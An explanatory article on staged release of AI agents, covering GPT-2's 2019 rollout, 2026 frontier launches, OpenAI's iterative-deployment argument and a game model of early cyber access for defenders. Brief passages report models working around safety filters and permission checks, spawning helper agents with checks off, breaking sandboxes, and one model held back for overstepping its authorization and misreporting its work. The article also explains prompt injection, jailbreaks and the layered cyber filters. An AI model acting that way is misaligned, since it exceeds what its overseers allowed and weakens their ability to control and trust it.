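# Staged release of increasingly capable AI agents and its effects on perception, competition and oversight

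## What staged release is and how a weaker agent comes out first

Staged release means making an AI system available in steps. The developer starts with a weaker version, a small group of users or a short list of permitted actions, and expands from there. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the term in 2019 when it published the language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and Google all used some form of staged release for their most capable AI agents, though their methods differed a good deal from OpenAI's in 2019.

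### Models, agents and releases

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until a computer running them produces useful output. A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces more text one token at a time. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a code terminal, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, reads the model's output, performs the action it describes, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the task is finished.

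Google's Gemini 4 Argon can carry out background tasks in more than 40 outside applications, including the grocery service Instacart, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026). Suppose a user asks it to buy the ingredients for a dinner for six. The agent picks a recipe, searches the shop's catalogue, fills the basket and replaces whatever is out of stock. Then it has to pay, and mistakes from that point on cost real money. Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026) reported that Google trained Argon to stop for human confirmation before actions that can't be undone.

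A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. Deployment is a broader term for any working use, including internal use, which is the developer's use of a model for its own work before or without a release. Outsiders see little of internal use, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some of it. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work. Monitoring of internal use had also found rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks switched off.

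Most customers use a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers. In both cases the developer keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the service at will. Other developers publish the weights, after which anyone can run or alter the model. In a restricted preview, only chosen customers, testers or government bodies have access. In a general release, any registered or paying user has access, though they may not all get the same model. Techzine reported that when GPT-5.6 became generally available, paying ChatGPT users got the flagship model, Sol, and free users had to use a smaller one, Terra.

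### Three practices under one name

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed AI systems on a scale of six levels of access:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged
- hosted, where users work through the developer's own interface
- API
- downloadable
- fully open, where the training data, code and documentation come along with the weights

She defines a staged release as one that proceeds in steps over a predetermined time, with the developer watching for misuse and studying possible harms between steps. GPT-2 fits this definition well. OpenAI released the four sizes over nine months and did research with outside partners during that time.

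Staged release fits a little oddly on the scale because it describes a change in access over time, while the other five levels each describe a fixed degree of access. The developer can also lose control of that change. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022. The company planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

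Developers of the leading commercial agents of 2026 keep the weights on their own computers, and every step of release falls somewhere between fully closed and API access. Because these steps don't end in publication of the weights, "staged release" has lost its fixed meaning, and people now use it for three different practices.

One way to stage a release is to give the public a weaker version first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the initial group included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and was to use the model to find and patch flaws in its own networks. The public got Claude Opus 4.7 a week later. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, described it as "less broadly capable"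 than Mythos Preview and as the first model on which the company would try out new cyber safeguards.

Another way to stage a release is to admit a few users first. On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners, and announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that everyone else would get access within weeks. The public got the same model on 9 July, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reported.

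The remaining practice is to limit a model's functions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, refuses advanced security work such as writing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI planned to relax these limits step by step for vetted specialists through a programme named Daybreak, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. A subscriber has the new model but can't use one of its abilities, possibly permanently.

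Launches often combine these approaches. Google gave Argon to selected cybersecurity partners and early testers in September, then opened it to paying customers in October. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that vetted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program get a version without the cyber guardrails. That version is still restricted.

### How a developer obtains the weaker agent

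Some methods of making a weaker agent produce a different set of weights, and users cannot recover the stronger model from those weights by prompting. Other methods keep the same weights and change the system around them. The developer can undo these changes by altering a setting, and outsiders can sometimes bypass them.

The simplest way to make a weaker agent is to train a family of models by similar methods at several sizes. A smaller model needs less computation for each token, so it runs faster and costs less, but it usually does worse on hard problems. GPT-5.6 came in what OpenAI called "three model sizes", Sol, Terra and Luna. How far a lower tier falls short depends heavily on the task. The November 2026 generation had two tiers, Astra on top and Sol below it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put GPT-6.2 Sol within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding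 test, at about a fifth of the cost. The gap was wider on the Intelligence Index, a single score that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Astra scored 62 and Sol 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Someone who used only Sol, and only for routine coding, could easily conclude that no better model was available.

A developer can also release an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, which Anthropic calls a snapshot. If training continues after the release, the public version lacks whatever the later training adds. This is about the easiest weight-level change for the developer to reverse, because a later snapshot is the same size and can replace the earlier one behind the same app. Users would have no direct way to tell that a more fully trained version existed.

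Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. In the classic form, the stronger model (the teacher) assigns a probability p(x) to every token x that could come next in a text, and the weaker model (the student) assigns its own probability q(x). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum, over all tokens, of p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x)), which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. A cruder form uses only the teacher's finished text, and the student trains on it as it would on human writing. The developer picks the training material and so has some control over which abilities the student learns. Adding an ability the student never learned requires more training, so a user cannot simply switch it on.

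A rival can also use the cruder form if it can collect enough of the teacher's answers. Anthropic complains of such "illicit distillation" in launch material covered by Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A developer may instead try to remove one ability during training. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.7's cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The company said it "experimented with efforts" to reduce them, which describes an attempt rather than a measured success. It also added automatic blocking of high-risk requests. Where the method works, ordinary users can't recover the ability, but the developer or anyone else who obtained the weights could restore it with further training.

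The method that Anthropic has used most visibly since June 2026 leaves the model whole and puts stricter safeguards in front of it. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users get, have identical weights. The system card describes how the cyber safeguards on Fable work:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity.
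2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines that traffic. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the exchange.
3. On most interfaces an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable's place.

Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber capability test it tried. It judged the model's cyber performance to be nearly equal to that of Opus 4.8. The classifiers hold back a large amount of capability. In one test on known flaws in Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off produced 245 full exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

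Outside the blocked fields, Fable can do everything Mythos can, so calling it the weaker agent is only partly right. For a lawyer or a web developer, the two are the same product except when a filter misfires. This happens because Anthropic set the filters cautiously and accepted that they would stop some harmless work. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of the next version, Fable 5.2, than with Fable 5.1. Some fields are only partly blocked. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which a program's defenders usually have, but refuses to look for them in compiled programs, which are often all that an attacker has.

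Filtering is the easiest method for the developer to reverse, since lifting the filter for an approved customer requires no new model. It is also the method that outsiders attack most, using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past safeguards. Anthropic judged that jailbreaking Fable 5.1 was "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The Stable Diffusion leak is still relevant because a thief who copied the weights would have the model without the separate classifier.

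A developer can also make an agent weaker by limiting its tools and permissions. A grocery agent that lacks permission to pay can still fill the basket. Google put Argon in its app for two subscription levels but kept Antigravity, a tool for coding with agents, for the more expensive one. Such restrictions work well inside a managed app but less well over an API, because a customer can write a scaffold that connects the model to the missing tools, unless usage terms, monitoring or rate limits prevent it. The developer might still keep an advantage if it had trained the model to work with its own private scaffold.

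Finally, a developer can cap the computation used on each task. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and allowing more of it often improves the result. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) describes a "max" setting, which gives the model more time to reason and check its work, and an "ultra" setting, in which four agents work in parallel by default. A cap reduces performance mainly on long, hard tasks, and by varying amounts. OpenAI reported strong gains from extra reasoning on a test of exploit writing. Anthropic found a smaller gain on another such test using a related method, in which software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 steps towards a full exploit. A user who can pay to run the same task several times, and can recognise the best result, can undo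 part of a cap.

### Dates and intervals

The first agents that operated a computer by looking at the screen reached the public after little or no preview for selected customers. Anthropic opened its computer-use feature to API customers as a public beta in October 2024. OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025 to US subscribers on its most expensive individual plan. That July, it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which was available on several paid plans.

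Restricted previews became common in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, dates the strictly limited release of Mythos Preview to early April, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version arrived on 9 June. Access varied among the November launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, went to a few vetted customers. Fable 5.2 went on general sale after selected partners had used it for some time, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying users on the day it was announced.

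| Agent or model | Restricted access | General access | Interval | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | None | October 2024, public beta for API customers | None | Anthropic's announcement |
| Operator | January 2025, one US subscription plan | July 2025, within ChatGPT agent | About 6 months | OpenAI's announcements |
| ChatGPT agent | None | July 2025, paid plans | None | OpenAI's announcement |
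| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | Never; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | About 2 months, to Fable 5 | *Behold Mythos!*; Axios |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: 9 June 2026 | Fable 5: 9 June 2026 | Same day; Mythos 5 stays restricted | Axios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days | OpenAI; Notebookcheck |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1: 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1: 1 September 2026 | Same day; Mythos 5.1 stays restricted | Anthropic |
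| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Paid plans, promised for "the coming days" | Days, as planned | OpenAI's announcement; Standart |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026, paying users | 13 days | Gulf News |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | None | Open-ended | The Indian Express |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: undated partner preview; Mythos 5.2: 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 9 November 2026 | Undisclosed for Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 stays restricted | Denar; Help Net Security |
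| GPT-6.2 Astra | Undated early users | 17 November 2026, paying users | Undisclosed | Mynavi News |

The waits for flagship models have been short, at 13 days each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google had set no public date for Argon when the restricted phase began. Solaiman wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, often months and sometimes years. By that measure, 13 days is long enough to find faults in the filters but too short to learn much about how a model affects its users.

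The restrictions on dangerous functions have lasted much longer. Three generations of Mythos have appeared since June and none has gone on general sale, although Anthropic has widened access through verification programmes and lets enterprise customers use Mythos inside a code-scanning product. OpenAI gives more customers access to older models as newer ones arrive. On the day it gave a few customers GPT-6 Cyber, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work.

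These intervals also leave out what happens before the first outside user gets access, and models that never reach outside users. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Bloomberg (2026) reported the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

Developers give three reasons for staged release. They argue that society adapts to AI agents by encountering them gradually, while the stakes are still fairly low. They also argue that defenders with early access can fix weaknesses before attackers have equally strong tools, and that sales of early versions help pay for later ones. One objection is that the public, which sees only the weaker agents, will misjudge what the strongest ones can already do.

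## The case for gradual public release

Since 2023 OpenAI has argued that people should get to know powerful AI in steps, starting with systems too weak to do great damage. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The policy is the main justification for letting the public use AI agents while they are still unreliable. OpenAI traces the policy to GPT-2, although the company and one of the people who worked on that release have since disagreed about what it showed.

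### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI set out its policy of gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company expected AGI to bring great benefits and possibly disaster. It also doubted that anyone could plan for AGI in the abstract, since most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong. It therefore chose to release less powerful versions first, to reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right".

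One argument for gradual public release is that it can reveal mistakes that testing misses. Testers can only try the uses they think of, and each only a limited number of times. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 independent tasks. The chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 1,000 tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 10%, so the developer would probably miss it. A million tasks by the public would produce about 100 cases. A developer can get some of this experience without a release, as Anthropic did by monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, but the staff of an AI company are an unusual group of users.

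The argument also depends on how slowly institutions adapt. A bank whose customers start using shopping agents must decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and a regulator may have to write a rule. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening, try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It wanted them to do this "while the stakes are relatively low". An agent that orders the wrong groceries causes a small loss, and the shop, the bank and the developer can change their procedures before a stronger agent handles a company's accounts.

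OpenAI did not commit to releasing every system. It thought that deployment could at some point do more harm than good, for example by empowering malicious actors, disrupting society or accelerating an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It also expected even a transition that started slowly to go quickly in its final stages, because AGI might speed up its own development. This prediction fits poorly with the rest of the argument, since society would have the least time to adapt when the systems were strongest.

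OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the policy a more theoretical basis. The company had previously thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for that moment, which means treating today's systems as more dangerous than they appear. OpenAI now thought the first AGI would be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

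Gradual release only works if lessons from one model carry over to the next. OpenAI conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might use the model only in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

OpenAI's chief executive restated the policy in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability, and that this "requires time", though he did not say how much. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods in which the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

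### Four sizes of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed. Each model released in that period had two to three times as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) as the one before.

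| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | Mean credibility of its news stories, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a stronger detector | 6.91 |

Between releases, four outside institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. They had to report progress every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's text.

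The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. Their first study used hand-picked stories. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, against about 75% for the two larger models, a rate statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. Hand-picking hides how bad the other stories are, so the follow-up used 300 stories per model with only automatic cleaning. Each story continued the first sentence of an article about a North Korean cargo ship. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a single score.

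The increase from 355 to 774 million parameters made a significant difference to the stories' scores, but the increase to 1.5 billion did not. The largest model's best stories still scored somewhat higher, and the researchers thought a bigger sample might make that gap significant. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested in their written comments that the story had no human author. These results gave OpenAI some reason to think that releasing the largest model would add little to the risk already created by the second largest, but they are less reassuring about the risk from both.

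To test a more deliberate kind of misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists. The four resulting models mostly kept to the vocabulary and arguments of their sources. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's work on detectors suggests that lessons from a weak model may not fully apply to a strong one. A detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was right 99.3% of the time on that model's text, but only 79.3% of the time on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A detector trained on the largest model's text scored about 96% or better on all four sizes. These figures are for one common method of generating text. Anyone who had only the smallest model, released in February, would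 have built a poor defence against the largest, released in November. OpenAI helped outsiders with this problem in May by publishing sample text from all four sizes while still withholding the two largest models.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans, no clear sharing of malicious code and no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by May, and participants mostly showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues interpreted this cautiously because state agencies and sophisticated criminals don't plan their operations on public forums. The public also didn't have the largest model until its release in November, so the earlier forum discussions couldn't show what people would have done with it.

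OpenAI partly hoped that the public would learn during the delay to be a little more suspicious of what it read. The Cornell studies measured how readers reacted to text from different models. They did not follow the same readers over time, so they can't show whether anybody became more sceptical between February and November.

Some researchers in 2019 thought OpenAI should have released more of GPT-2 sooner. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built GROVER, a similar model for writing fake news, and found that its largest version could recognise text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. They argued that developers should release large generators because defenders need them. OpenAI's team replied that a release also helps attackers and that no detector is foolproof. The team had also found that a non-generative model detected generated text better than a GPT-2 of equal capacity, which weakens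 the case for publishing the generator as a defence.

Others tried to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to prove that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's team accepted that secrecy would not work for long, because they had already described the model and motivated people could copy it.

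### Excess caution or iterative deployment

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of its older view that AGI would arrive in a sudden breakthrough, and called its behaviour at the time "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, and that many safety experts had appreciated OpenAI's care given what it knew at the time.

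Brundage was the second author of the 2019 report, so he was defending his own work. The report supports him on the method. It states that OpenAI staggered the releases to allow time for risk analysis and to use findings from smaller models in decisions about larger ones, which is more or less how OpenAI now defines iterative deployment. A year after the dispute, Altman conceded a good part of Brundage's point by crediting the fear about GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to discover that policy, though he still called the fear "a misplaced worry".

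The delay could have been justified even if the worry was misplaced. The expected harm from an immediate release was the probability of serious misuse, as judged in February 2019, multiplied by the harm that a delay would prevent in that case. The delay was worth it if this was greater than the loss from making everyone wait nine months. Later events suggest that the harm would have been small, but OpenAI had to estimate the probability before those events, and much of the evidence that lowered the estimate came from work done during the delay.

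Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supported iterative deployment for the systems of the time and saw GPT-2 as an example of it working, because OpenAI tested the theory that the model was harmless while it could still stop. OpenAI could only stop the release of sizes it had not yet published, since nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Mowshowitz also distinguished between open and closed iterative deployment, because a developer that can still intervene after something goes wrong can responsibly move faster. By that reasoning, the case for moving faster is stronger for the commercial agents of 2026 than it was for GPT-2.

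Mowshowitz disagreed with OpenAI mainly about whether AI progress is continuous. He listed GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 and other systems as plausible cases of sudden jumps in capability, and expected more important jumps later, at which existing safety measures might stop working. If capability grows exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm before becoming cautious will react too late. He thought iterative deployment could be great only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it cited that model's failings and did not mention society needing more time.

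### From text to agents

The first public agents, Anthropic's computer-use beta and OpenAI's Operator, fitted the policy because both started with a limited group of customers. Agents also strengthen the argument about testing, partly because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document and the agent obeys it as though it came from the user. A recipe page, for example, could contain a line telling the agent to send the user's saved address to a stranger. To measure the danger, a developer builds a set of such pages, runs the agent on them and counts how often the attack succeeds, then repeats the test after a fix. This shows how well the fix works against attacks the developer already knows. Attackers on the open web will look for others, and their number and variety depend on how many people use the agent and what it has access to.

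The claim that early mistakes do little harm looks weaker for agents than for GPT-2. A false news story does harm when somebody believes it, so readers and editors have a chance to step in, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect immediately. A weak agent with a payment card and access to someone's email can do more damage than a more capable one with neither. Limiting harm therefore depends at least as much on an agent's permissions as on the strength of its model. Argon, for example, pauses for confirmation before irreversible actions, and Operator's narrow availability limited how many people any one flaw could affect.

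Public use also shows developers where their safeguards are too strict. When a filter blocks a harmless request, the customer has a reason to complain, whereas a tester may never think of the request. Developers can easily collect these lessons and quickly apply them. They differ considerably from the lessons about jobs, law and trust that OpenAI described in 2023.

### What a successful first stage can miss

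In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI. One was "deploying powerful models in stages", which meant widening access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. They invited 303 people and got 76 complete responses, mostly from academia and non-profit organisations, with only about 8% of respondents working in industry. Respondents had to assume that each measure was required by law and overseen by a competent regulator. Those conditions are much more favourable than the ones under which developers stage releases now.

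Many respondents agreed with OpenAI that staged deployment can reveal unforeseen problems while few people are exposed to them, and that it gives developers time to adapt their safeguards. But it was not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out as priorities, which included independent audits before release and the reporting of safety incidents.

Some risks appear only at scale. If one job applicant uses an agent to send 200 applications, employers will hardly notice, but if most applicants do it, employers can't read them all and may stop accepting open applications. A preview with a few thousand users could run for a year without revealing this problem, because no individual user does anything wrong and the agent works as intended. A larger group of users will also include people whose circumstances the early users didn't share.

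Malicious users can also wait for general release. Someone planning a fraud has little reason to try it during a closely monitored preview when everyone will have the same agent in two weeks. This matters most when a stage limits access only for a fixed time. It matters less for Claude Fable, because its cyber safeguards stay on after general release.

Both problems can make a successful first stage falsely reassuring, another of the respondents' concerns. Suppose early users complete 10,000 tasks without a serious failure. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000, so if the public then gives the agent 10 million tasks, the early record is consistent with up to 3,000 serious failures. This estimate assumes that early users behave like later ones, so it is too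 optimistic if the worst users wait until later stages.

Developers could learn more from the first stage of a release by choosing early users differently. Companies tend to admit partners they trust, who may have similar needs and may not want to lose their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets in early. Such a board could bring a wider range of uses into the first stage and reassure auditors that they would keep their access if they published unflattering results.

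Admitting users gradually is also different from increasing capability gradually. Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues had 15 attendees of an AI safety conference rate an earlier list of measures, which included "preventing capability jumps". Under this measure, developers would not deploy models far more capable than any existing ones, and might limit each increase in training computation to about a factor of three. The final survey did not include this measure. Yet OpenAI's argument needs something like it, because careful previews won't make a transition gradual if one of the models is far more capable than the last.

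### Adaptation in weeks

GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each. The Cornell and Middlebury reports date from October 2019, eight months after the first release, and followed extensive negotiation over access. The Middlebury researchers called their work a first set of experiments and had yet to run a survey on whether people could tell real extremist texts from fake ones. If each stage had lasted only 13 days, the gap between the restricted and general releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI would have had none of these results when it decided whether to release the next size. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that there was no standard length for a stage, so a two-week stage doesn't break any accepted rule.

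A supporter of gradual release could reply that what people learn from one version carries over to the next. People learned from Operator, ChatGPT agent and the agents that followed, so by the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in November 2026, they had 22 months of practice with agents that use a browser. This seems right for habits, since someone who has learned to check an agent's shopping basket before paying can do the same with next month's agent.

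Gradual release works less well for institutions that need to examine a particular system before they respond. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If new versions keep arriving every ten to twelve weeks, a regulator that takes a year to study an agent and write a rule will publish the rule four or five versions late. Some of those versions will be minor, and a well-written rule might cover them all, but the regulator can't know that in advance. A defence designed for a weaker model may do badly against its successor, as OpenAI's detectors for GPT-2 showed.

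A preview of two weeks therefore adds almost nothing to the time that schools, courts and regulators have to adapt. The important interval for them is the one between substantial increases in capability. In each of its texts from 2023, 2025 and 2026, OpenAI gives society's adaptation as a reason for releasing systems gradually, but it does not explain in any of them how it would tell that society had adapted to one level of capability and was ready for the next.

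## The case for giving defenders the stronger agent first

Software maintainers can check whether a given flaw has been fixed, whereas schools and courts have no clear way to tell when they have adapted to a new AI agent. Anthropic and OpenAI give some maintainers early access to agents that are good at hacking. Whether this works depends on how much time defenders need and whether they fix the flaws they find.

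### Why attackers are faster

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner didn't intend, such as show one customer's messages to another. To find one, an agent reads the code, looks for a missing check, and runs the program to see whether the mistake is real. It may then write an exploit. An attacker needs the exploit to break in, while a defender wants it to prove that the flaw is real and measure the damage it could do. A developer therefore can't easily build an agent that does only the defender's work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledged these "dual-use risks". By then, the company's models had gone from solving 27% of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76% in November.

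An attacker who has found a flaw only has to write the exploit. The defender has to write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and distribute it, and then users have to install it. If the flaw is in a hospital's prescription software, for example, the supplier can't just delete the faulty lines, because a patch that stops prescriptions from printing might do more harm than the flaw. The attacker may not mind if the exploit works only half the time.

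The patch can also help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, a technique called diffing, to see which lines changed and work back to the flaw. Everyone who hasn't installed the patch is then exposed. In a statement in Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, OpenAI predicted that within a few years even less capable models might write exploits for disclosed flaws.

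Security researchers have long given defenders extra time by keeping new flaws secret. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that is sooner. This works only while nobody else finds the flaw or leaks it. *Dirty Frag*, a notice on the Linux news site LWN.net, describes a case where secrecy failed. Hyunwoo Kim had found a flaw that gave ordinary users full control of a machine on all major versions of Linux, and had planned a coordinated announcement for 12 May. The flaw became public before any patch existed, and Kim then published the details early, including exploit code, at the request of the software's maintainers.

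### A game with a window

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping individual flaws secret will protect defenders less and less, because an attacker with a good agent can easily find the same flaws. They propose controlling access to the agent instead, and model its release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

The developer moves first and chooses a window, W, which is the number of rounds during which only the defender has the new model. Until the window closes, the attacker has to use the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The developer can also keep it from both of them for the whole game. For a window of W rounds, the developer's payoff is:

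U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare and c is the penalty for each round of delay. Welfare is the negative sum of the damage from attacks and a small penalty for each action the defender takes. An attack on an unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage per round. Landolt and colleagues set c at 0.05 units.

The defender and attacker then race for up to 48 rounds. Each attempts one step per round, and the step succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the model in use. For every possible window, the researchers work backwards from the last round to find the best play for both sides, then pick the window with the highest payoff.

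A step that succeeds with probability κ in each round takes 1/κ rounds on average, so the expected time for each side is the sum of 1/κ over its steps. The table gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the next model in the study.

| Step | Side | Rate with Opus 4.6 | Rate with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
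| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Ship the patch | Defender | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected rounds** | **Attacker** | **11.7** | **7.1** |
| **Expected rounds** | **Defender** | **13.2** | **10.2** |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2. A round is seven days, so the attacker is ready after about 50 days and the patch comes out three weeks later. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, and the defender finishes about a week and a half earlier.

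After a patch ships, machines stay vulnerable until they install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that about a ninth of all machines do so each week, based on an industry figure of 63 days for fixing a known flaw. As a rough illustration, suppose each side takes its average time, rounded to a whole number of rounds. With equal access, the attacker starts attacking in round 8, the patch ships in round 10, and the attacker does 7 units of damage before every machine is patched. An attacker limited to Opus 4.6 starts in round 13 and does a little over 2 units.

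Equal access was less of a problem with weaker models. At the paper's rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attacker needs about 39 rounds on average and the defender about 35, because GPT-4o was bad at writing exploits. The attacker is expected to finish first only with Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The defender always had more tasks to complete, but this didn't put it behind until agents became good at the attacker's tasks.

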